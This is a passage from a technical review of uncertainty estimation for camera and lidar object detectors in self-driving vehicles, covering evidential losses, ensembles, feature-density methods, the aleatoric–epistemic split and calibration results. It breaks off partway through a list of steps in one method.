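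Almost all of the 30,720 grid positions contain no object centre, so Nallapareddy and colleagues gave the few centres more weight in the loss. This weighting raised AP for moderately difficult cars on KITTI from 76.4 to 87.3 in an otherwise identical model. A dense detector therefore needs a modified version of the loss designed for classifiers.

EvCenterNet's centre scores had a calibration error of 4.5% on KITTI, compared with 5.8% for plain CenterNet and 1.7% for an ensemble of five. When the researchers applied the detectors to BDD100K without retraining, EvCenterNet had an AP of 33.4 for cars, compared with 30.0 for the ensemble and 27.6 for CenterNet. They reported only accuracy on BDD100K, so the experiment does not show whether the uncertainties stayed reliable there.

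### Uncertainty that does not shrink with more data

Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, attribute two formal requirements to Bengs and colleagues (2022): epistemic uncertainty must decrease as the training sample grows, and it must vanish in the limit of infinite data. Bengs and colleagues argued that evidential classifiers violate these requirements.

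Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, found errors in the 2022 proofs but reached the same conclusion with a more general analysis. For a common family of evidential losses, they proved that training pulls the evidence for class k towards a fixed target:

eₖ = (true probability of class k) / λ

The engineer chooses λ, the weight of the penalty on evidence, before training. The target evidence adds up to 1/λ, so with K classes the uncertainty is K / (K + 1/λ). For three classes, the uncertainty is 0.03 if λ = 0.01 and 0.23 if λ = 0.1. The formula does not include the number of training images.

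Shen and colleagues confirmed this by training networks on increasingly large samples. Test accuracy improved, but the epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant. The estimated aleatoric uncertainty, which should depend only on the data, changed with λ. The loss used by Sensoy and colleagues also has a fixed target, although that target has no simple formula.

Most of these losses set a target for the evidence only on images like those in training, so whether the network gives little evidence on unfamiliar images depends on how it happens to extrapolate. Some methods also train the network to give little evidence on unfamiliar images, but this helps only if those images resemble what the vehicle will encounter.

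Evidential methods have given good results in detecting unfamiliar images. Jürgens and colleagues explain that this task requires only relative uncertainty, meaning that an unfamiliar image gets a higher value than a familiar one. Shen and colleagues agree that engineers can use the methods for this task. On the photograph dataset CIFAR-10, smaller values of λ always improved the detection of unfamiliar images. The smallest value they tried was 0.0001. With ten classes, that sets the target uncertainty to 0.001 for every familiar image, however ambiguous.

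A vehicle could use evidential uncertainty to rank boxes and treat the most uncertain ones with caution, but an uncertainty of 0.1 does not mean a 10% chance of error. An engineer could fit a correction that converts the uncertainties into probabilities, but it would have the same weakness under dataset shift as a correction fitted to ordinary scores.

*Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) proposes replacing the evidential loss with one whose training target is derived from a description of which network weights are plausible given the data. The paper claims that the resulting single-pass estimate captures epistemic uncertainty properly.

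### Moving the cost into training

Shen and colleagues attribute the fault to using a single trained network, which cannot show how its predictions would differ with other training data or another random initialization. They propose distillation, in which a manufacturer trains several networks beforehand and then trains one network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. The vehicle then runs only that one network, since running several takes a lot of compute.

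If three networks give an object probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 of being a car, a network distilled from them learns a wide distribution centred on 0.5, whereas it learns a narrow one if all three give 0.5. Shen and colleagues trained the original networks on different random subsets of the data. Their distilled classifier and one distilled from an ordinary ensemble outperformed standard evidential methods at detecting unfamiliar and misclassified images, especially on the 100-class dataset. Their classifier's epistemic uncertainty also fell with more data. The extra computation is confined to training because the vehicle runs only one network.

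Detectors are harder to distill because the boxes of the original networks must be matched, although this can be done offline. The distilled network learns only from the distillation images how much the original networks disagree. If none of those images contain fog, it may not reproduce the disagreement that fog would cause.

Three other approaches keep extra computation in the vehicle but avoid full repeated runs:

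- A multi-input network processes several images together and returns a separate prediction for each. In use, it receives copies of the same image, and the differences between its predictions indicate uncertainty. It needs wider input and output layers, and the predictions must share the capacity of one network. *LiDAR-MIMO* uses this design for lidar scans.
- Variance propagation passes a mean and a variance through each layer instead of a single value, which roughly doubles the work in the layers it covers. The usual calculation assumes that a layer's inputs vary independently. With weights of 2 and 1 and input variances of 1 and 4, the output variance is then 4 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 8, but it would be 16 if the inputs always rose and fell together.
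- Gradient-based scores measure how strongly the network's weights would change if its own prediction were the correct label. For the last layer of a detector with sigmoid scores, the size of the gradient is (1 − score) × the length of the feature vector. With a length of 20, a box scored 0.9 gets a value of 2 and a box scored 0.6 gets 8. This takes almost no time, but gradients for earlier layers require a backward pass, which software built only for inference may not support.

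### Distance from the training data

Another group of methods measures how far a network's features for an input lie from its features for the training images. The main obstacle is feature collapse, in which the network maps unfamiliar objects to the same features as familiar ones. For example, a network that recognises bicycles by their wheels may give an electric scooter nearly the same features, so the distance between them may not separate the two.

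Distance-aware methods constrain training so that different images keep different features. One technique penalises the network's gradients with respect to the image, which slows training considerably. Spectral normalisation, which takes less compute, limits how much each layer can stretch its input. SNGP combines spectral normalisation with a final layer based on a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance grows with distance from the training data.

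Feature-density methods instead fit a probability distribution to the training features and treat low density as a warning. A Gaussian over 256 features needs a covariance matrix of 65,536 numbers for each class, so ten classes take 2.6 megabytes at 32 bits per number. Evaluating the density at all 8,400 grid positions of a YOLO detector would take about 5.5 billion multiplications per frame, but evaluating it only for 20 boxes that pass the operating threshold would take about 13 million.

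*CertainNet* (Gasperini, Haug and colleagues, 2021) modifies CenterNet to score each grid position by how far its features are from a class centroid. The detector stores this centroid, a typical feature vector, for each class and updates it during training. The score follows a bell curve, falling from 1 at the centroid to 0.61 at one standard deviation and 0.14 at two. An earlier classifier used the same idea, but applying it directly to detection made training unstable and gave an AP of only 76.4 for KITTI cars. Several changes, including a new penalty that keeps features close to their centroid, raised the AP to 89.4.

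CertainNet estimates the uncertainty of a box's size from the boxes predicted at neighbouring grid positions. If the final box is 40 pixels wide and two equally scored neighbours are 36 and 44 pixels wide, the uncertainty is 10% of the width. This requires no extra pass, but neighbouring positions use nearly the same part of the image, so their boxes can all have a similar wrong width.

Both research groups timed their detectors. The table converts their frame rates to milliseconds per image:

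| Method | Tests by Gasperini and colleagues | Tests by Nallapareddy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CenterNet, one pass | 49 | 48 |
| EvCenterNet | – | 54 |
| CertainNet | 61 | 62 |
| Dropout, five passes | – | 240 |
| Ensemble of five | 196 | 243 |

EvCenterNet added about 10% to the running time and CertainNet about 23% in its original tests. At those rates, a 30 ms detector would take about 33 ms with EvCenterNet and 37 ms with CertainNet. Both groups measured on desktop or workstation graphics cards, and the percentages may differ on an embedded chip.

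Gasperini and colleagues also measured calibration under shift, for cars and with detectors trained only on KITTI:

| Test data | Measure | CenterNet | Ensemble of five | CertainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | AP | 89.2 | 89.8 | 89.4 |
| KITTI | Score calibration error (%) | 10.5 | 16.9 | 4.6 |
| KITTI | Location calibration error (%) | 7.2 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| BDD100K | AP | 34.5 | 26.8 | 40.9 |
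| BDD100K | Score calibration error (%) | 7.8 | 25.6 | 4.9 |
| BDD100K | Location calibration error (%) | 25.7 | 3.3 | 14.8 |
| nuImages | AP | 43.9 | 35.3 | 53.1 |
| nuImages | Score calibration error (%) | 5.5 | 17.7 | 7.8 |
| nuImages | Location calibration error (%) | 27.1 | 3.4 | 16.2 |

CertainNet's scores were well calibrated on BDD100K, but plain CenterNet's were better calibrated on nuImages, and CertainNet's location uncertainty became much less accurate on both datasets. The ensemble's low location error is partly misleading, because it detected 3,229 cars on nuImages compared with CertainNet's 4,905, and Gasperini and colleagues warn that their uncertainty measures favour detectors that return only a few confident boxes.

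The ensemble results also differ greatly between the two groups. Nallapareddy and colleagues measured a calibration error of 1.7% on KITTI, averaged over three classes, while Gasperini and colleagues measured 16.9% for cars. On BDD100K, the ensemble was more accurate than a single CenterNet in Nallapareddy's tests and less accurate in Gasperini's. Gasperini and colleagues blame their merging rule, which they had tuned on KITTI, for how it combined the five lists of boxes. A comparison between a single-pass method and an ensemble therefore depends heavily on how well the researchers merged the ensemble's boxes.

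### Single-pass methods under dataset shift

Detecting an unfamiliar image is different from predicting which outputs are wrong. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2021) tested how well uncertainty estimates predict wrong outputs in image classification and in semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. The tests used corrupted photographs and Cityscapes scenes, and images from the driving simulator CARLA with a setting sun and increasing rain.

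Many of the methods don't output probabilities, so the researchers measured ranking instead of calibration in the strict sense. The table shows how often, in percent, a random wrong prediction had a higher uncertainty than a random correct one. Guessing gives 50%. Softmax entropy is the entropy of an ordinary network's class probabilities and needs no extra training. DDU and MIR both use feature density:

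| Method | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, corrupted | Cityscapes, corrupted | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 78.2 | 76.2 | 81.5 | 85.4 |
| Dropout | 86.6 | 81.8 | 84.6 | 84.3 |
| Ensemble | 85.0 | 82.4 | 83.5 | 86.3 |
| SNGP | 83.3 | 78.8 | 83.3 | 85.3 |
| DDU | 67.3 | 63.5 | 73.1 | 46.7 |
| MIR | 79.0 | 72.6 | 72.9 | 74.4 |

Postels and colleagues conclude that SNGP is the only single-pass method that consistently beats softmax entropy. Their results support this on the three corrupted datasets, but on CARLA softmax entropy was marginally better and DDU did worse than guessing. Stronger regularisation did not reliably improve how well the distance-aware methods ranked predictions by uncertainty.

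Postels and colleagues argue that feature density gives weak results because features contain information irrelevant to whether a prediction is correct, and because the density ignores the predicted class probabilities. For example, a car in an unusual colour may have a low density even though the network classifies it correctly. A blurred figure that could be a pedestrian or a cyclist may have a high density because the training set contains many such figures, although the network often misclassifies them.

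These tests did not cover box positions or missed objects, so the methods might rank differently on a detector. They still suggest that density should supplement the detector's own score, as it does in the correction by Beemelmanns and colleagues.

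## Separating noise in the data from gaps in the model's knowledge

A blurred figure that could be a pedestrian or a cyclist causes aleatoric uncertainty, while an electric scooter causes epistemic uncertainty in a detector trained without scooters. Engineers want to tell the two apart because the remedies differ. A self-driving vehicle can reduce aleatoric uncertainty by slowing down until the figure is closer, or the manufacturer can fit a better sensor. The manufacturer can address epistemic uncertainty by collecting more data or narrowing the operating domain, the set of roads and conditions in which the vehicle may drive itself.

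### Splitting the entropy of sampled predictions

Suppose an ensemble or a series of dropout passes gives M class distributions p₁ to p_M for one object, with average p̄. The standard decomposition is

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + I

where H is the entropy. The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the members is the aleatoric part, because it reflects the doubt within each member and ignores their disagreement. The remainder, I, is the epistemic part. It is the mutual information between the class and the choice of member, or how much one would expect to learn about the class by finding out which member is right. Depeweg and colleagues applied this decomposition to Bayesian neural networks in 2018.

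Two pairs of members can have the same average prediction and split differently. The uncertainties are in nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms:

| Members' probabilities for "car" | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

The parts in the second row add up to 0.69 before rounding. A planner that receives only the averaged score of 0.5 cannot tell the two cases apart.

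For each anchor's box edges, BayesOD adds an aleatoric variance, which is the average of the predicted variances, to an epistemic variance, which is the variance of the predicted positions across passes. If three passes place an edge at 97, 100 and 103 pixels, each with a standard deviation of 4, the aleatoric variance is 16 and the epistemic variance is 6. The total variance is 22, a standard deviation of 4.7 pixels.

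### How the split entered computer vision

Kendall and Gal (2017) made the variance version widely known in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* They built networks for semantic segmentation and for estimating the distance to every pixel. The distance network predicted a mean and a variance for each pixel, much as a variance head does for a box edge, and they measured the spread of the means over 50 dropout passes. The segmentation network predicted a Gaussian distribution for each logit and averaged the class probabilities over random draws from these distributions.

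Aleatoric uncertainty was high at object boundaries, on reflective surfaces and at long range. Epistemic uncertainty was high for things that were rare in the training images, such as people in one of the distance datasets.

To check that the estimates matched the definitions, Kendall and Gal varied the amount of training data and then tested on a different dataset. Make3D contains distance measurements from a laser scanner, CamVid contains street scenes, and NYUv2 contains indoor scenes. The two tasks use different units, so only figures for the same task are comparable:

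| Task | Training data | Test data | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | A quarter of Make3D | Make3D | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Distance | All of Make3D | Make3D | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| Distance | A quarter of Make3D | NYUv2 | 0.388 | 15.0 |
| Distance | All of Make3D | NYUv2 | 0.461 | 4.87 |
| Segmentation | A quarter of CamVid | CamVid | 0.106 | 1.96 |
| Segmentation | All of CamVid | CamVid | 0.111 | 1.36 |
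| Segmentation | A quarter of CamVid | NYUv2 | 0.247 | 10.9 |
| Segmentation | All of CamVid | NYUv2 | 0.264 | 11.8 |

In Kendall and Gal's experiments, more training data lowered epistemic uncertainty on familiar images and left aleatoric uncertainty nearly unchanged, as the definitions require. They also concluded that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on unfamiliar images. This held for distance estimation, but in segmentation aleatoric uncertainty more than doubled, from 0.111 to 0.264. Training the segmentation network on four times as many street scenes also did not lower its epistemic uncertainty about indoor scenes.

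### Where the boundary blurs

A learned variance is an estimate, and it can be wrong on unfamiliar inputs. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori (2022), in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, trained networks on 1,000 points from a curve whose noise grew with x, for x between 0 and 10. Between 10 and 15, outside the training range, the true noise kept growing, but an ensemble predicted a constant noise level. Similarly, a detector's variance head trained on clear days could predict the same variance for a car's edge in fog as in sunshine.

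*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) treats corrupted photographs as unfamiliar inputs, which should raise epistemic uncertainty, while *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) treats low image resolution as noise, which should raise aleatoric uncertainty. Fog fits both descriptions, since it removes contrast that no training can restore, and a detector trained on clear images has not learned what a faint outline means.

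Retraining can separate epistemic from aleatoric error. Suppose a detector's edges are typically 12 pixels off in fog, and 7 pixels off after training on many foggy images. The squared error has dropped from 144 to 49, so 95 of it was epistemic. If more foggy images bring no improvement, the remaining 49 is mostly aleatoric.

A detector also needs to distinguish data noise from gaps in the model's knowledge separately for class and position, because the results may differ. An electric scooter in plain view can have sharp edges but belong to an unfamiliar class, while a half-hidden car is easy to classify but has an edge that is hard to locate. Class uncertainty is measured in nats and position uncertainty in squared pixels, so adding them makes no sense.

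The formula also counts matching errors as epistemic uncertainty. In the earlier example of two pedestrians merged into one group, each edge's position had a variance of 26. The formula treats all 26 as epistemic, although 25 came from the merge and no amount of training data would remove it.

Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric also depends on the inputs and the model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which is random to an ordinary observer but predictable to one who knows the coin's exact physical state. Similarly, uncertainty about a distant pedestrian may be irreducible for a detector that uses only a camera but not for one that also uses lidar. If the software shrinks each frame to 640 by 640 pixels, some of the uncertainty is irreducible for a network that receives the smaller image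 but not for one that receives the original.

Researchers also disagree about how to classify errors caused by a model that is too simple. Some definitions call this uncertainty aleatoric because more data would not remove it, while others call it epistemic because a better model would (*Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, ICLR Blogposts). Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) classify it as epistemic and argue in *Why machine learning models fail to fully capture epistemic uncertainty* that current methods miss it.

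### Estimates of the two kinds rise and fall together

If the decomposition worked as intended, an image could have a high value for one kind of uncertainty and a low value for the other. Mucsányi and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with twelve methods that produce a distribution over class probabilities, including dropout, ensembles and evidential networks. They calculated the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates, which is 1 if the two rankings of the images are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method.

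Some correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates is unavoidable because ImageNet has fewer training images in the regions where images are ambiguous, so both kinds of uncertainty are high there. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated this unavoidable part at no more than 0.45 and attributed the rest to the decomposition formulas. One likely reason is that ensemble members give flatter class probabilities on unfamiliar images, which raises the aleatoric estimate as well.

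Two separate methods gave a better pair of estimates for noise in the data and gaps in the model's knowledge. The Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's features lie from the training features, recognised corrupted images well, and its estimates were unrelated to disagreement between human annotators. They had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with those of an ordinary network. However, the method had been fitted on corruptions of the same severity as the test images, and its advantage disappeared at the next severity level.

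Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori also found that the two estimates interact, though they did not report a correlation. On photographs of faces labelled by emotion, the Flipout method assigned all the uncertainty to the aleatoric part in every example they examined. Ensembles separated the two kinds of uncertainty best. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) found that neither the entropy formula nor the method with Gaussian logits separates them.

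These experiments used classifiers and simple regression problems. Detectors could do worse, because errors in merging boxes also affect the estimates.

### The case against the entropy formula

Wimmer and colleagues accept the mathematics of the decomposition but argue that its parts do not measure what their names suggest. Suppose a two-class model gives equal weight to every class probability from 0 to 1. Its epistemic uncertainty should be as high as possible, because it has no information favoring any of those probabilities, but the formula gives 0.50 nats of aleatoric uncertainty and only 0.19 of epistemic.

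The epistemic part reaches its maximum of 0.69 when half the ensemble members predict a probability of 0 and half predict 1. These predictions exclude every probability in between, so they arguably reflect more knowledge than complete ignorance would. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between predictions, not ignorance. The epistemic part is therefore zero if all the networks in an ensemble make the same mistake with the same probability.

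They also object to treating total uncertainty as the sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Before training, total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If they share a scale, subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty leaves zero aleatoric uncertainty, even for a truly ambiguous figure. The difference is therefore at best a lower bound on the true noise.

Experiments supported these concerns. On CIFAR-10, the aleatoric estimates were high for small training sets and fell as the sets grew, although the amount of data does not affect the true noise in the images. Shrinking images to 3 by 3 pixels sharply reduced accuracy, but the epistemic estimate stayed low in most tests.

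ICLR Blogposts describes the dispute as a conflict between definitions, one based on disagreement and one based on how many explanations remain plausible.

### Proposals to replace the two-way split

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), presented at ICML 2025, argues that the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" cannot cover all the quantities researchers use them for. It proposes starting from a decision and the loss from each possible mistake. It defines uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action, and the reducible part as how much that loss would fall with new data from a stated source. Uncertainty then equals the variance under squared error and the entropy under log-likelihood loss.

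The result can differ from the entropy formula's. Suppose, as in Taylor and colleagues' trade-off, that a missed object costs as much as nine false positives. A box with an average probability of 0.5 has an expected cost of 0.5 if the system keeps it and 4.5 if it drops it, so the system should keep it. The table shows how much the expected cost would fall if an engineer could find out which of two members is right:

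| Members' probabilities | Epistemic part (nats) | Expected cost now | Expected cost once resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

Resolving the disagreement in the first row would not improve the decision. At a probability of 0.1, keeping the box and dropping it have the same expected loss, so the system can keep the box whichever member is right.

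Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, challenges the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data removes. In his example, all the training data come from one region and the question is about another. No amount of data from the first region reduces the uncertainty, but a single observation from the second removes it. This uncertainty is epistemic under the entropy formula but not under the definition based on more data.

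Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data of the same kind would remove and a part that requires data from elsewhere. A detector may learn nothing about snow from a million more frames from a sunny city. If snow appears in one frame in 100,000, another 10,000 frames from the same source will probably not help either.

Young also proves that, for two idealised kinds of training, disagreement within an ensemble depends on the training procedure, not on the true epistemic uncertainty. In one, the members agree completely even though uncertainty remains. In the other, their disagreement comes from the random starting weights, and its size depends on a setting the engineer chooses. Real detectors may not match either case exactly, but the proofs are a reason not to treat ensemble variance as a measurement of missing knowledge.

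*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) adds a third category, ontological uncertainty, for doubt about whether the model's variables and categories are adequate. For example, a detector with no scooter class has this problem no matter how many bicycles it was trained on.

### What the split is still good for

Not all critics want to abandon the terms. ICLR Blogposts recommends keeping them as rough labels, as long as researchers state exactly what they mean and which task an estimate should solve. It also cites the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who see the labels as a way to communicate which uncertainties a modeller intends to reduce. Once a manufacturer has settled on the sensors, the network and the sources of new data, it can use this distinction to work out which errors more labelled images would remove and which need different hardware, and include the answer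 in a safety argument.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* also acknowledges that the split helps in choosing new training data. In its experiments, models trained on images selected by mutual information were better than those trained on images selected by total entropy, even though mutual information was often the worse estimate of how far uncertainty would eventually fall. A manufacturer could use mutual information to rank frames from its test vehicles for labelling, and skip frames where glare makes every ensemble member equally unsure.

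Researchers are also trying to make the estimates more reliable. *JUCAL* (2026) keeps both kinds of uncertainty and calibrates them jointly for classifiers. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, released 13 partly synthetic datasets with known true uncertainties, so researchers can check estimates directly instead of through substitutes such as corrupted images.

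A vehicle rarely needs to separate the two kinds of uncertainty, because slowing down is a sensible response to either. Total uncertainty is also easier to estimate. In tests by Mucsányi and colleagues, most methods ranked wrong predictions as more uncertain than correct ones about as well as an ordinary network did. On ImageNet this ability hardly changed as corruption grew stronger, even when accuracy fell below 25%, but on the smaller CIFAR-10 it got worse as accuracy fell.

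## Uncertainty in lidar and multi-camera 3D detection

A box on a camera image shows where an object appears in the frame, but a vehicle plans its path in metres, so 3D detectors place boxes in the space around the vehicle. Each box has seven parameters: three for the position of its centre, three for its length, width and height, and one for its heading, the direction it faces.

Lidar measures distance directly but returns few points from distant objects. Its pulses leave the scanner at fixed angles, so a car at 40 metres returns about a sixteenth as many points as the same car at 10 metres. Most pulses also stop at the first surface they hit, so when only the rear of a car is visible, the detector must estimate its length. Cameras capture a distant car in many more pixels than lidar has points, but the detector must infer the distance from appearance, and its largest errors usually lie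 along the line of sight.

### Uncertainty about a heading

A variance head can describe the centre and size of a box with Gaussian distributions, as in 2D. Headings need a different distribution because angles wrap around. A Gaussian treats headings of 359° and 1° as 358° apart, when they differ by 2°. Both *LiDAR-MIMO* and Beemelmanns and colleagues use the von Mises distribution, a bell curve on a circle. Its density at heading θ is proportional to exp(κ cos(θ − μ)), where μ is the predicted heading and κ measures how concentrated the distribution is. For large κ it resembles a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1/√κ radians, so κ = 100 corresponds to about 6°. The training loss is

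loss = ln I₀(κ) − κ cos(θ − μ)

where θ is now the true heading and I₀, a Bessel function, keeps the total probability at 1.

The von Mises distribution has only one peak, so it cannot represent the ambiguity when the front and back of a car look alike in a sparse scan. Suppose a detector always finds the car's axis correctly but unpredictably confuses front and back in 10% of cases. The loss is then lowest at a κ of about 2.9, or a standard deviation of roughly 34°. The detector would therefore assign substantial probability to headings well to either side of the car's axis, although the true heading always lies along it.

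### Matching boxes by distance

In 3D detection, the same position error lowers IoU more for small objects than for large ones. Shifting a box by 0.3 metres both forwards and sideways reduces its IoU to 0.64 for a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, but to 0.14 for a pedestrian with a footprint of 0.6 by 0.6 metres. The driving dataset nuScenes therefore matches boxes to objects by the distance between their centres. In their tests on nuScenes, Beemelmanns and colleagues set the limit at 2 metres, so both shifted boxes count as true positives. A box centred 1.9 metres from a pedestrian's centre also counts, even though it does not touch the pedestrian.

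Their version of LaECE corrects for this by replacing IoU with 1 − distance/2. A box 0.5 metres from the true centre gets a target of 0.75, and one 1.9 metres away gets 0.05.

As with IoU matching in 2D, the limit removes the largest errors from the matched boxes, so a correct variance can look too large.

### How lidar uncertainty varies with distance and occlusion

Feng, Rosenbaum and Dietmayer (2018), in *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, built an early lidar detector that estimated both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. It converts each scan into a top-down map of the scene and detects vehicles on it. A variance head estimates aleatoric uncertainty as noise in the box corner positions, and the spread over 40 dropout passes estimates epistemic uncertainty. The researchers trained the detector on 9,918 KITTI frames and tested it on 2,010.

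The aleatoric estimate rose with distance (correlation 0.54), while the epistemic estimate had almost no correlation with distance (−0.03). Corners hidden from the sensor had higher aleatoric uncertainty than corners facing it. Epistemic uncertainty fell as the boxes' IoU rose, and it was often high for false positives and for vans and trucks, which were rare in the training data. The two estimates were thus much better separated than those of the ImageNet classifiers that Mucsányi and colleagues tested. *LiDAR-MIMO*, however, reports epistemic variance that also increased with distance, based only on a comparison of two cars in one frame.

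The 40 passes ran at 0.3 frames per second, far too slow for a vehicle. A second study by Feng, Rosenbaum and colleagues, *Leveraging Heteroscedastic Aleatoric Uncertainties for Robust Real-Time LiDAR 3D Object Detection* (2018), kept only the variance heads, which added 2 ms to a network that took 70 ms. Training with these heads raised the 3D AP for moderately difficult cars on KITTI's test set from 55.5 to 62.6, apparently because the network learned less from noisy examples.

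The second study also showed that a variance head can respond to gaps in the training data. Most cars in KITTI point in one of four directions, along or across the road. Average heading uncertainty increased with the angle between the predicted heading and the nearest of these directions, with a correlation of 0.99. Feng and colleagues suggest that the network had too few examples of other headings. If so, more data would reduce this uncertainty, although the method labels it aleatoric.

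### Rescaling lidar variances

Neither of these studies checked whether the variances were the right size. *Can We Trust You?* (Feng, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2019) checked this for a faster lidar detector and found that they were not. The detector's position error kept falling during training, but its calibration error tended to rise from about the 65th epoch.

They corrected the variances with temperature scaling and isotonic regression, and then applied the corrections fitted on KITTI to nuScenes, which differs in location, weather and lidar sensor. The table gives the calibration error averaged over the score and the box outputs, where 0 is perfect:

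| Correction | KITTI | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.159 | 0.218 |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on KITTI | 0.059 | 0.126 |
| Isotonic regression, fitted on KITTI | 0.011 | 0.120 |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on 1% of nuScenes | – | 0.078 |
| Isotonic regression, fitted on 1% of nuScenes | – | 0.030 |

Corrections fitted on KITTI removed almost half of the calibration error on nuScenes, so the error must have been largely in the same direction on both datasets. Isotonic regression was nearly perfect on KITTI but lost most of its advantage over temperature scaling on nuScenes. Recalibrating with a small sample of nuScenes labels worked far better than either method fitted on KITTI. Kuzucu and colleagues later found that a few labels from the target dataset were similarly useful for 2D detectors.

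Isotonic regression has a drawback for tracking because the corrected distribution is no longer Gaussian, and many trackers follow objects from frame to frame with Kalman filters, which assume Gaussian errors. Temperature scaling keeps the distribution Gaussian. LaserNet, another lidar detector from 2019, predicts a mixture of Gaussians for each box, which can describe several competing positions but is also harder to use in a Kalman filter.

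Correcting each parameter separately ignores correlations between their errors. For cars straight ahead, Feng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between errors in distance and errors in length, because the detector locates the near end well but has to infer the far end. Suppose it locates the rear of a car with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres and estimates the length with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The standard deviation of the centre is then 0.27 metres. A planner that treats centre and length as independent would calculate 0.37 metres for both bumpers, which is almost four times too large for the rear and too small for the front, where the correct value is 0.51 metres. Beemelmanns and colleagues also predict independent variances for centre and size, so their method has the same limitation.

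### Ensembles on KITTI and nuScenes

*LiDAR-MIMO*, the multi-input network for lidar scans, computes a map of features from one scan, duplicates it, and passes the stacked copies through a shared network with two output heads. Combining the raw scans instead would have increased data processing time by a factor of 2.8, and the detectors lacked the capacity for a third head. The table gives the results for PointPillars, a fast lidar detector, on KITTI:

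| Method | Time per scan (ms) | AP |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 36 | 62.4 |
| Multi-input network, two heads | 45 | 64.6 |
| Ensemble of two | 64 | 65.4 |
| Dropout, four passes | 100 | 61.7 |
| Ensemble of four | 112 | 67.2 |

After temperature scaling for each class, the sampling methods had similar calibration errors, at 0.20 to 0.23 for classes and 0.06 to 0.07 for boxes. The comparison includes no calibrated single-pass detector, so it doesn't show whether sampling improved calibration.

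On nuScenes, sampling lowered accuracy and did not help calibration. Beemelmanns and colleagues tested six dropout passes and an ensemble of six on two transformer-based detectors. One is PETR, which combines the images of six cameras, and the other shares PETR's design but reads lidar scans through an encoder called SECOND. The table shows results on clean data, with D-ECE in percent:

| Method | D-ECE, camera | AP, camera | D-ECE, lidar | AP, lidar |
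|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, uncorrected | 8.6 | 38.3 | 15.5 | 54.5 |
| Dropout, six passes | 9.5 | 36.9 | 16.5 | 51.8 |
| Ensemble of six | 9.1 | 33.2 | 16.0 | 50.8 |

The ensemble raised AP on KITTI but lowered it on nuScenes, probably because of how the boxes were merged. KITTI has three classes, while nuScenes has ten, including traffic cones and barriers that often stand close together. Clustering merged boxes from neighbouring objects, as in the earlier example of two pedestrians. Using twelve samples instead of six did not help, and neither did changing the clustering settings.

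The box variances were even worse. For the camera detector, the miscalibration area of the box centre was 29% for the ensemble and 36% for dropout, compared with 4% for a variance head. If every variance were wrong by the same factor, the ensemble and dropout areas would mean typical errors of about three and four times the predicted standard deviation. The comparison puts these sampling methods at a disadvantage because, according to the paper's description, their variances came only from the spread of the clustered boxes. That spread leaves out sensor noise, the part of the uncertainty that grows with distance. Adding the average predicted variance, as BayesOD does in 2D, would have widened their predicted ranges.

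Evidential methods avoid merging, and researchers have applied them to lidar segmentation, which assigns a class to every point. *Invascal* (2026) compares several evidential losses on the SemanticKITTI dataset and finds that the penalty on evidence has the largest effect on calibration. The penalty can also spread the predictions too widely and so worsen the uncertainty estimates. This agrees with Shen and colleagues' finding that the engineer's choice of penalty fixes the size of the uncertainty. Segmentation has no boxes or missed objects, so the result may not apply to detection.

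### Corrections that depend on familiarity

The method of Beemelmanns and colleagues, Query2Uncertainty, adjusts the correction for each box according to its feature density. It calculates the density from the detector's object queries, which are lists of 256 numbers that the network refines layer by layer until each describes one candidate object. The method has four steps:

1. Run the detector on the training set and store the final query for every correctly detected object.
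2. For each class, fit a normalising flow to the stored queries. A flow is a network that reshapes a simple Gaussian into a complicated distribution and can calculate the density at any point.
3. For a new query, add up the densities under all classes, weighted by how common each class is, and rescale the logarithm of the sum to between 0 and 1.
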